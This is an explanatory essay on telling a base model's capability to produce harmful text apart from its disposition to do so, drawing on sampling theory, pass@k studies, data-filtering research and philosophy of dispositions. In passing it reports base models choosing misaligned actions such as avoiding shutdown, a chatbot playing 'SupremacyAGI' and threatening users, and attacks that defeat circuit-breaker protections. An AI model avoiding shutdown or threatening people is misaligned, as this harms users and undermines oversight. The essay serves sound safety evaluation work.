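# Distinguishing capability from disposition when a base model produces harmful text

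## What a base model does when it continues a harmful text

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Given the beginning of a document, it writes a continuation. Some continuations are harmful, such as a slur, a threat, or a method for making a weapon. People who test models for safety want to know whether such an output reflects a capability (what the model can reliably do under some suitable conditions), a disposition (what the model would tend to do under stated conditions), or mostly the document that the tester gave it to continue. This is harder to determine for a base model than for a chatbot, because a chatbot nearly always answers in one voice, while a base model will continue text in almost any voice.

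### Predicting the next token

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous collection of documents and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in each document. The objective is the same whether the document is a recipe or a racist rant.

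Continuing a text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing a story like this depends on some representation of what each character wants and believes. Readers wouldn't take David's reference as a sign that the model is a bad colleague, but it is harder to be as cautious when the model writes a death threat.

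A continuation comes out one token at a time, in steps that Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A decoding program picks one token and appends it, then the process repeats on the longer text. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, a customer-service model has four options with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The last option is to deny the customer's request. A program that always takes the top option ("greedy" decoding) will never pick it. A program that samples, drawing at random in proportion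 to the probabilities, will pick it about once in fifty tries. Raising the temperature to 2 increases that to about one in thirteen without changing the model.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the continuation:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

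The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If a model gives each token in a 100-token passage a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A low probability for one exact harmful paragraph therefore means little. The useful figure is the combined probability of all continuations of some type, such as those that contain a working method. Testers estimate it by drawing many samples and counting how many are of that type.

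The sampling settings also determine what text can appear. Temperature alone never reduces a token's probability to zero, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A model under plain temperature sampling can therefore write any text, but so can a generator of random strings, so this sense of "can" is too weak to be much use. Two common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often between 0.90 and 0.95. With either setting, a harmful continuation may fail to appear simply because the decoder discarded one of its tokens.

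### Prompts and frames

The prompt is the text the model continues. When a prompt contains a request, the frame is everything else in the prompt that indicates what kind of document it is and who is speaking.

Adding a small frame to a prompt can greatly change how a base model continues it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a base model given only the question of what the capital of France is. The model may well respond with more questions, about the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because runs of such questions are common in its training text. If the tester labels the question as a user's and adds a label for an assistant's reply, the model gives the answer, because the prompt now looks like a document in which somebody answers.

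Suppose one person in a text asks another for working directions for making a lethal poison at home, and we change only the text around the request.

In a chat transcript, the request follows the user label, and the prompt stops just after the assistant label. In a crime novel, a woman says the same words to a retired pharmacist, and the prompt stops at the quotation mark that opens his reply. In a forum thread, the request is the opening post, a few replies follow, and the prompt stops after the next poster's username. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses a forum layout like this to prompt base models. The prompt consists of a thread title, the original poster's name and text, the replies so far and the next speaker's name. It contains no instructions, and the model starts writing straight after the name.

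The three frames make different continuations plausible. The assistant in the transcript may refuse or comply, depending on what sort of assistant the text so far suggests. The pharmacist may lie, change the subject or say something that sounds technical, and the novelist doesn't need the chemistry to work. The next forum post could be a joke, an insult, a moderator's warning or a set of directions, and which is most likely depends a good deal on the forum. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that act in interactive settings, where the story around a task shifted their behaviour even against instructions about which persona to adopt.

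### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces the base model and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training, which comes later and is cheaper, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples they have chosen, such as good answers to users. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, often based on human judgements.

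A post-trained model still writes by scoring possible next tokens, drawing one and appending it. Post-training changes which continuations are probable, especially in the chat format. Prompting alone can produce some of that change. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations in the prompt, each showing the assistant behaving helpfully.

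The boundary between the stages is also less clear than the terms suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which the team deliberately included instruction data to lay the groundwork for post-training. The result still counts as a base model, but it has seen plenty of text in which one person fulfills another's request, so an assistant-like reply from such a model need not be surprising.

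### Three kinds of harmful text

"Harmful text" covers things that have little in common. Abuse is text that insults or demeans. Usable instructions are directions that would help someone do harm. In a hostile statement, a speaker in the text declares an intention or wish to hurt people. The forum thread about poison could contain all three within a few posts, if one user calls the asker a slur, another supplies a method and a third names the person he wants to poison.

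Writing abuse takes little ability, since any model that writes fluent English can write an insult. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 sentence-level prompts from English web text, showed that early pretrained models could produce toxic language even from prompts that looked innocuous. The web text used to pretrain several of these models contained a significant amount of offensive material. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of continuations by Google's GLaM model closely followed the toxicity of the prompt.

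Instructions are different because they have to be correct. A page can have the numbered steps, quantities and confident tone of a recipe and still fail to produce a working poison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that this difference matters. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text from which they had filtered out material related to biological threats. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of such threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them this knowledge.

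Other groups had filtered toxic and generally harmful content out of training text, with worse results. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small subset of documents, but can't remove toxicity or attempted compliance with a harmful request because neither needs precise knowledge. This hypothesis rests on a comparison across studies with different models and tests. The idea of attempted compliance is still useful, because a base model may try to answer the poisoner without being able to.

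Hostile statements, like abuse, take little knowledge to write, and a threat to poison the neighbours requires no chemistry. In February 2024, as Understanding AI recounts, users found a prompt that addressed Microsoft's Copilot chatbot as "SupremacyAGI" and complained of being legally required to worship it. Copilot played the part, demanding that users kneel and threatening them with torture and death. Copilot was a post-trained product, but the pattern is familiar from fiction and a base model can continue it just as readily. The difficulty is deciding whether to attribute such a threat to the model or to a character it is writing.

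### What a single output leaves open

A base model might continue a forum thread with what looks like a method for making a poison, or continue a chat transcript with a refusal. We can't tell from either output whether the model could have written something else, how probable the text was, or whose words the model was predicting.

A model's inability to answer a harmful prompt can look like good behaviour. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 500 harmful prompts in Hausa and recorded a refusal rate of 100%. Their paper calls this the base model, but it had already been through instruction training. An automated judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low in quality. The model had often failed to engage with the prompt at all, and it was little help with harmless Hausa prompts either. Likewise, someone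 has to check whether the method in the apparent poison recipe would work before the recipe counts as evidence of dangerous knowledge.

One sample doesn't show how probable the text was. The GLaM tests drew 25 continuations for each prompt, and even mild prompts were very likely to yield at least one that most reviewers would judge toxic. This can happen even when the rate of abuse is low. If one continuation in twenty is abusive, a batch of 25 will contain at least one about 72% of the time. Refusals also vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four post-trained models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the prompts changed at least once between refusal, partial help and compliance. Larsen tested no base models, but they are probably no steadier, since they have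 had no training towards a consistent answer.

The pharmacist's refusal and his consent are both lines of dialogue that the model writes for a character. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model, with a thought about a secret goal that it must not reveal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", the stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal, and think it more likely that the model drew on a familiar type of character from its training text.

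The answers matter because they call for different fixes. If the danger is the model's knowledge of how to make the poison, developers can try to remove that knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did, although their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Removing knowledge about the poison would not address the insults on the forum.

When training text makes harmful continuations likely, developers can change the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave base models scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model whose training text was about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems chose it 9% of the time. Removing harmful text is less certain to work. Sam, Goyal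 and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared four training schedules by having base models complete the openings of harmful prompts. Under standard sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

If the prompt has led the model to write as the wrong speaker, the remedy is to change the character it is writing as. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to assistant-like behaviour. The researchers found it in two post-trained models, then pushed the base versions along it. The base models' self-descriptions tended to shift towards helpful human types, which suggests that much of the assistant character was there before post-training began.

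## When a model is able to produce harmful text

A capability is something a base model can do, but people use "can" more or less strictly. Every model can write every text if the word is used loosely enough, while under a very strict use, a model lacks any ability that one tester's prompt failed to bring out. A useful definition lies between these, and the easiest way to reach it is to start with the loosest one and see what goes wrong.

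### Possible outputs and reliable success

Under the loosest definition, a model can write any text to which it gives a probability above zero, and so can a generator of random strings. One such generator, called UNIFORM in the philosophical literature on machine capabilities, ignores its prompt and picks each token with equal probability from its vocabulary. It could output a working method for making a poison. But if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the probability of any particular 100-token text is 50,000⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ such texts described a working method, the chance of getting one of them would be about 10⁻³⁷⁰. UNIFORM has no ability in chemistry, so it could produce a working method only by luck.

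The obvious fix is to require reliability, so that a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it succeeds at X across a range of test questions. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, any examples in it, and the sampling settings. Success under some conditions is enough because a model that fails with one prompt may do well with another. How reliable the model has to be depends on the harm. A company with millions of users may worry about abuse that appears once in a thousand replies, but a model that gives a working method for making a poison once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which method works.

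Reliability under some prompt is still too weak a test of capability, because the prompt may supply the answer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot will give the correct sum every time without doing any addition. Similarly, if a prompt sets out a complete method and then has a character read it aloud, a base model may reproduce the method perfectly, but the tester supplied the chemistry. Memorised test questions cause a similar problem, since a model can score well on them by repeating answers from its training text.

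### The conditional analysis

The philosophical account that introduced UNIFORM, the Conditional Analysis of Model Abilities (CAMA), deals with these cases by adding a condition about what the output is aimed at. Slightly simplified, it runs:

A model is able to do X if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many test questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X.

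The chatbot that outputs 57 on command gives no evidence of addition under this definition, because the best explanation of its output is that it repeated a number from the prompt.

To apply the definition, a tester first decides what counts as doing X and what counts as succeeding at it. The tester then collects outputs under several sets of conditions, discards those that weren't directed at X, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If the model reliably succeeds under any one set of conditions, it has the ability.

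Taken literally, the definition makes it trivially true that UNIFORM succeeds whenever its output is directed at chemistry, because none of its output is directed at anything. The testing procedure avoids this problem only if enough outputs remain after sorting. A tester who discards 990 of 1,000 outputs has ten left, which is weak evidence for a claim about ability.

The account also proposes sorting the outputs by changing the prompt and checking whether the output changes. An output directed at X should change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The chatbot with the fixed answer fails because it would still give 57 for 24 + 34.

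### Recited and composed instructions

The same test can separate a model that recites harmful instructions from one that composes them. If a base model continues the forum thread about poison with a method that an expert judges workable, the tester could change the opening post so that the asker lacks one of the materials or has different equipment. A model working out a method should adjust it, and the adjusted version should still work. A model repeating a page from its training text will tend to produce the same steps regardless, or change the names of things without changing the procedure to match. Changing the asker's username should make no difference to the method in either case. Testers can also run this test more safely on a harmless task of matching difficulty.

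Sampling a base model rarely gives the same continuation twice, so the tester has to compare the methods rather than the wording. A change that is irrelevant to the chemistry may also affect what kind of text the model produces. If the tester rewrites the opening post in formal English, the model may continue it as a chemistry forum where a moderator steps in, and no method appears at all. Because the text would then be about something else, the missing method would be little evidence of whether the model had recited the first one.

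The test measures only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two processes that always give the same outputs. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question to rule out an answer from memory. For some very specific tasks, almost any change to the prompt is relevant.

Recited instructions can be just as dangerous as composed ones, since a method that works is equally useful wherever it came from. The test matters because the two abilities extend to different cases. A model that recites can supply methods from its training text, while one that composes may also help when the published method doesn't fit the asker's situation. The claim "The model can give instructions for making poisons" is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies whether the model recites or composes them.

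### What "trying" means for a base model

Calling an output "directed" at X is close to saying that the model was trying to do X, and CAMA's proponents use "directed" that way for convenience. An output counts as an attempt if treating it as one best predicts how it would change with the prompt. They don't mean that the model has a will or intention.

Even this thin notion is useful for harmful text, because a base model often produces such text while its output is directed at something else. When it writes the retired pharmacist's reply in the crime novel, the continuation may be best explained as directed at a convincing scene. A tester who counts wrong chemistry there as a failed attempt will underestimate the model. The pharmacist may also be a liar who gives a false method on purpose. A tester could check this by making him honest and desperate to help while leaving the chemical question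 unchanged. If the errors disappear, they were part of how the model portrayed the character and did not show a lack of capability.

The notion of trying also separates two ways of raising performance. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt mainly makes the model attempt the intended task instead of some other continuation. Asking it to reason step by step mainly raises its chance of success when it does attempt the task. Post-training on human preferences, by contrast, can leave a harmful ability largely intact while making attempts at it much rarer. In symbols, if we count only successes that come from real attempts:

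P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose a base model attempts to give a method in 2% of its continuations of a forum thread, and half of those attempts work. Another model attempts it every time, but only 1% of its attempts work. Both succeed in 1% of continuations, yet the first model is far more capable, and a differently framed prompt might bring its success rate close to 50%. Capability and disposition can vary independently, so the success rate is a poor measure of either.

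If post-training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt at hate speech, it would be natural to say that the model could no longer write it, even though the statement "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. One amendment is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model. A natural measure of availability for a language model is the total probability of all the continuations that would count as making the attempt. This makes the definition depend on probability again, but only as a matter of degree, and an attempt with a probability of 10⁻³⁷⁰ isn't available in practice. Base models seldom raise this problem with abuse, since many ways of framing a prompt make abusive text likely.

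### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says. A tired person who garbles a sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone has applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a fair comparison has to allow for constraints on performance that are unrelated to the ability being compared. For a language model, an unsuitable prompt is one of these constraints. Giving two models an identical prompt can therefore be unfair to one of them, and it may be better to compare each model's results under the conditions that suit it best.

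Testers have to infer a person's competence, but they can read a language model's probabilities directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that these probabilities could be a basis for locating the model's competence. Its responses to prompts that ask questions would then be its performance. Their example is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or can quote the fragment and ask the model which word is most likely to follow. Asking requires an additional skill, since the model has to report on the fragment as well as process it.

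Across four experiments with six models, Hu and Levy found that reading a model's probabilities generally worked as well as asking it questions, or better. The two methods tended to agree less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such questions can't establish that it lacks the underlying knowledge of language. Most of the six models had some instruction training. Base models have had less practice at answering questions, so the gap between the methods could well be larger for them.

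The same method can test for dangerous knowledge. A tester can take a passage from a technical protocol, write a correct and an incorrect version of the next step, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The model doesn't generate any text, so it can't produce harmful instructions or a character's refusal. But the probabilities still depend on the kind of text the step appears in. A correct step may be likely in a laboratory manual but unlikely in a thriller. A model might also assign the correct step a higher probability because its wording is more common, or recognise every step without being able to write the full procedure. For some kinds of knowledge, probabilities are better evidence than answers, but they don't measure competence independently of the test conditions.

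### Success within k attempts

Another way to look past a single poor performance is to let the model try many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A model with a 1% success rate will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Failing every one of many attempts is evidence that a model lacks a capability, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. A model with a 1% success rate has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and at a 0.1% success rate the chance is 77%.

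*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this form of post-training, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. RLVR has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and the researchers asked whether it had given the models new abilities or made existing ones easier to bring out.

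The mathematics experiments used base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each base model and its trained counterpart received the same prompt, with no solved examples. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Experiments on programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although most of those started from models that already had some post-training.

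A correct answer could be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On a harder competition set, the researchers found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly for the base model, and for four of six for the trained model.

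They also measured how likely the base model found the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens in the solution. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the base model's own more typical solutions. This part of the study covered only two problems, so it illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it.

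Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability did not exceed that of the base models. Distillation, however, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the results at every value of k.

### The replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on two sets of competition problems, from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training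 data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva.

Their result conflicts less with the hand-checked cases than it appears to, because the two studies measured different things. Yue and colleagues asked whether a base model had produced valid reasoning at least once for a problem, whereas Wen and colleagues measured how the chance of valid reasoning grew with the number of attempts. A base model can occasionally reason validly even if it reaches most of its correct answers without valid reasoning. The judge in the later study could also make mistakes, although the researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

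Work in 2026 suggests that much depends on how the training is done. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, success within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while success on a single attempt kept rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the model could not solve within 256 attempts became solvable. As training went on, the model became unable to solve others, and these losses increasingly hid the gains in the average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems where the base model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives a different one. Training can then reinforce the more common answer until it displaces the correct one.

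This kind of training might struggle to add abilities because, with the commonly used algorithm, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. The algorithm has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so none is favoured. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving the model a small number of worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then returning to reinforcement learning. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. At least three of the five starting models had already had some post-training, so the figures aren't purely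 about base models.

A base model does not always limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but post-training often makes reliable what the base model did only occasionally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers similar evidence from arithmetic, where training changed the distribution of final outputs but left the model's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. A handful of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability from a base model is therefore weak evidence that an assistant developers may later make from it will lack that capability.

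### When many attempts stop showing ability

If p is above zero, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ approaches 1 as k grows, however small p is. With unlimited attempts, pass@k therefore sinks back to the loosest definition of "can", and UNIFORM passes every test. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show that the trouble can start much earlier. One of their sets of probability problems had only 30 different answers. Someone who picked among those 30 at random would do rather well:

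| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.3% (a guess among 30 answers) | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The starting model in the experiment, which had been through instruction training but not RLVR, solved every problem in the set within 8,192 attempts.

One proposed metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the first model rises to 99.9% while the second stays at 50%. But if a model must succeed at least 80% of the time, the first scores zero. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weight shifts towards values of τ near zero as k increases.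 At k = 256, half the weight falls on values of τ below about 0.3%.

On unfamiliar problems of five types, the starting model solved 14.9% at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. The best trained version solved 33.6% and 23.3% at those rates. The starting model solved many problems at least once in thousands of attempts, but its success rate on most of them was very low.

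A model's success within k attempts is best compared with what random guessing would achieve in the same number of attempts, because no single value of k separates ability from luck. Random guessing can produce the short answer to a mathematics problem, but not a long, working set of harmful instructions. Even one success in 1,000 attempts at such instructions is therefore evidence that the model has some relevant knowledge, though that knowledge may be a memorised page.

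Picking out a successful sample is harder for instructions on making a poison than for mathematics or code. A mathematics benchmark comes with an answer key, and a computer program can be run against tests. Someone who samples 1,000 methods for making a poison has to find the one that works, which may take more expertise than the model saved them. If an expert does the selecting, the result shows what the model and the expert can do together. Abusive text is easier to select because anyone can recognize an insult.

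### A model that lacks the knowledge

Even when a model fails repeatedly, a better prompt might have worked. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training text by O'Brien and colleagues, provides a much stronger case of real incapacity because the researchers controlled what the models could learn.

The researchers used a language model to extract a list of terms that signal biological threats from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which cut 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of them. All the models, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens. None received formal instruction training, so they count as base models.

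The standard test of what the models knew has four options per question, and always choosing the longest option gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately by its perplexity, so that the model could not compare the options. This method is close to the direct reading of probabilities that Hu and Levy recommend. On this version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

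The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for another 10,000 steps, which amounted to two complete passes through the same 24,453 documents, or about 305 million tokens. The models largely withstood this training. Earlier protections, which developers had added after pretraining, had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

Training on the missing material can't by itself show whether a model is recovering old knowledge or learning something new, so a second experiment is more revealing. The researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text that didn't focus on biological threats. One model was protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Its protection quickly failed. The Wikipedia text was an unlikely source of the specialist answers, so the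 model had probably known them all along. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores.

The evidence is limited because the models were small and weak for their size, and the tests covered facts associated with biological threats, not the ability to carry anything out. Some attacks on the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the version without visible options. The researchers suspect that these attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple choice. They also acknowledge that a better attack might recover more, so their results apply only to the attacks they tried.

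To test how well the models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

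Under the conditional analysis, good answers with the abstract in the prompt are evidence that the model can read and extract information, much as the chatbot's 57 was evidence that it could repeat a number. A tester could confirm this by changing a fact in the abstract and checking whether the answer changed to match. The ability still matters for safety if the model can search for such papers itself. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could use it directly, so the model would probably add little.

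## What it means for a model to have a disposition

A base model's disposition is what it would tend to do under stated conditions, such as how often it would write a working method for a poison, and after which prompts. We can know that a model is able to write one without knowing either of these things. Philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes for an object to have a disposition, and several of the problems they found also arise when testing language models.

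### Fragility and the simple analysis

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever touches it, so its fragility can't consist in anything it has done. The natural thought is that it consists in what the glass would do, which is break if someone hit it. The philosopher Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis. In general form, it runs roughly:

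An object is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if exposed to S.

For a language model, the stimulus is a prompt and the response is a type of continuation. A base model that has never processed a particular forum thread may still be disposed to continue it with abuse. Because the model samples its tokens, what it "would" do has to be expressed as a probability, but the analysis otherwise applies easily.

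Lewis thought the analysis was false and credited the refutation to the philosopher C.B. Martin. The trouble is that an object can have a disposition without showing it, or give the response without having the disposition.

### Masks

If someone packs a fragile glass in foam and then hits it, it won't break, but it is still fragile. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, explains how packing can prevent the break. When a glass shatters, a few bonds break first, then the glass deforms, and then many more bonds break. Packing inside the glass prevents the deformation, so it masks the fragility without removing it.

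A prompt can change how often a base model produces harmful text. Suppose a model continues a certain forum thread with abuse 40% of the time. The tester adds a notice at the top saying that moderators ban anyone who insults other members, and the rate falls to 2%. The weights are the same in both cases, so whatever in the model led to the abuse is still there.

Lewis suspected that masking is only a matter of how we describe a disposition. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, and that an antidote masks this disposition. Or we can say that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. The second description suits language models better because it requires the tester to state the conditions. This model writes abuse in 40% of its continuations without the notice and 2% with it, and both figures are accurate for their conditions.

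The comparison with a glass packed in foam fails in one respect, because a base model has no normal case equivalent to the unpacked glass. It always continues some text or starts from an empty page, and an empty page is a condition like any other. We could equally call the thread without a notice the unusual case.

Some philosophers try to define dispositions without referring to a normal case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by Manley and Wasserman that a glass is disposed to break when hit if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the detailed situations in which something hits it. The packed glass still has this disposition because most of those situations involve no packing.

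Deciding how much each situation should count is very difficult for language models. Suppose a model writes a threat in 60% of its continuations of villains' speeches and 0.1% of its continuations of anything else. Its overall rate is about 30% if half the test prompts are villains' speeches, but about 0.7% if one in a hundred is. A single reported rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which the evaluator may have chosen without noticing.

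### Mimics

An object can also give the response without having the disposition. Johnston imagines a gold chalice so garish that an angel has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would break if dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the angel would be the cause.

If a model copies a death threat from its prompt, the output is poor evidence that the model tends to write threats, just as a method copied from the prompt is poor evidence of chemical knowledge.

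A base model that produces harmful text is only partly mimicking its prompt, because it computes the probability of every token it adds, including those it copies. The practical question is how much of the harmful content came from the prompt and how much from the model.

Whether a copied threat should count depends on what the tester wants to know, and two of Lewis's cases show why. In one, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. It seems wrong, or at least misleading, to call the dish fragile, because we expect fragile things to break more directly. HIV also kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections, but we still call it a lethal virus. A company that wants to keep threats off its website may count every threat, whatever its source, while a researcher who wants to know whether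 a model tends towards hostility should exclude the copied ones.

### Finks

The third kind of counterexample is a disposition that vanishes when someone tests it, which philosophers call a finkish disposition. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell the moment anything hits it that will make it unbreakable. The glass would not break if struck, but until the spell is cast it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line, which are fragile. Similarly, a fast circuit breaker can cut the current in a live wire as soon as something touches it.

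Finks can also work in reverse. Martin described a device that senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire would then carry a current, but only because of the device.

A prompt that looks like a safety test and makes the model's continuations harmless is, strictly, a mask rather than a fink, because a fink changes the object itself and a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Further training changes the weights, so it can act as a fink. For example, some testers train a model on harmful examples to see what it then produces. If it produces abuse, the training may have created the tendency the tester was looking for.

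Lewis repaired the analysis by adding a condition about the object's own properties. Slightly simplified, an object is disposed to give a response if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The glass's molecular structure is such a property, and the obvious candidate in a language model is its weights, or some pattern in them.

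To define a model's disposition, we have to hold its weights fixed but let its internal activity vary. Lewis points out that holding everything inside an object fixed would be too much. A glass whose inner state never changed could not bend or vibrate, so it could not break. Similarly, a model whose internal activity never changed could not process a prompt.

The repair deals with finks, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it seems not to help with masks, since a glass packed in foam keeps its structure and still doesn't break. The repair does help distinguish between safety measures. A filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs is like the foam. Post-training changes the model itself, so it is more like annealing, the heat treatment that makes a glass joint less fragile.

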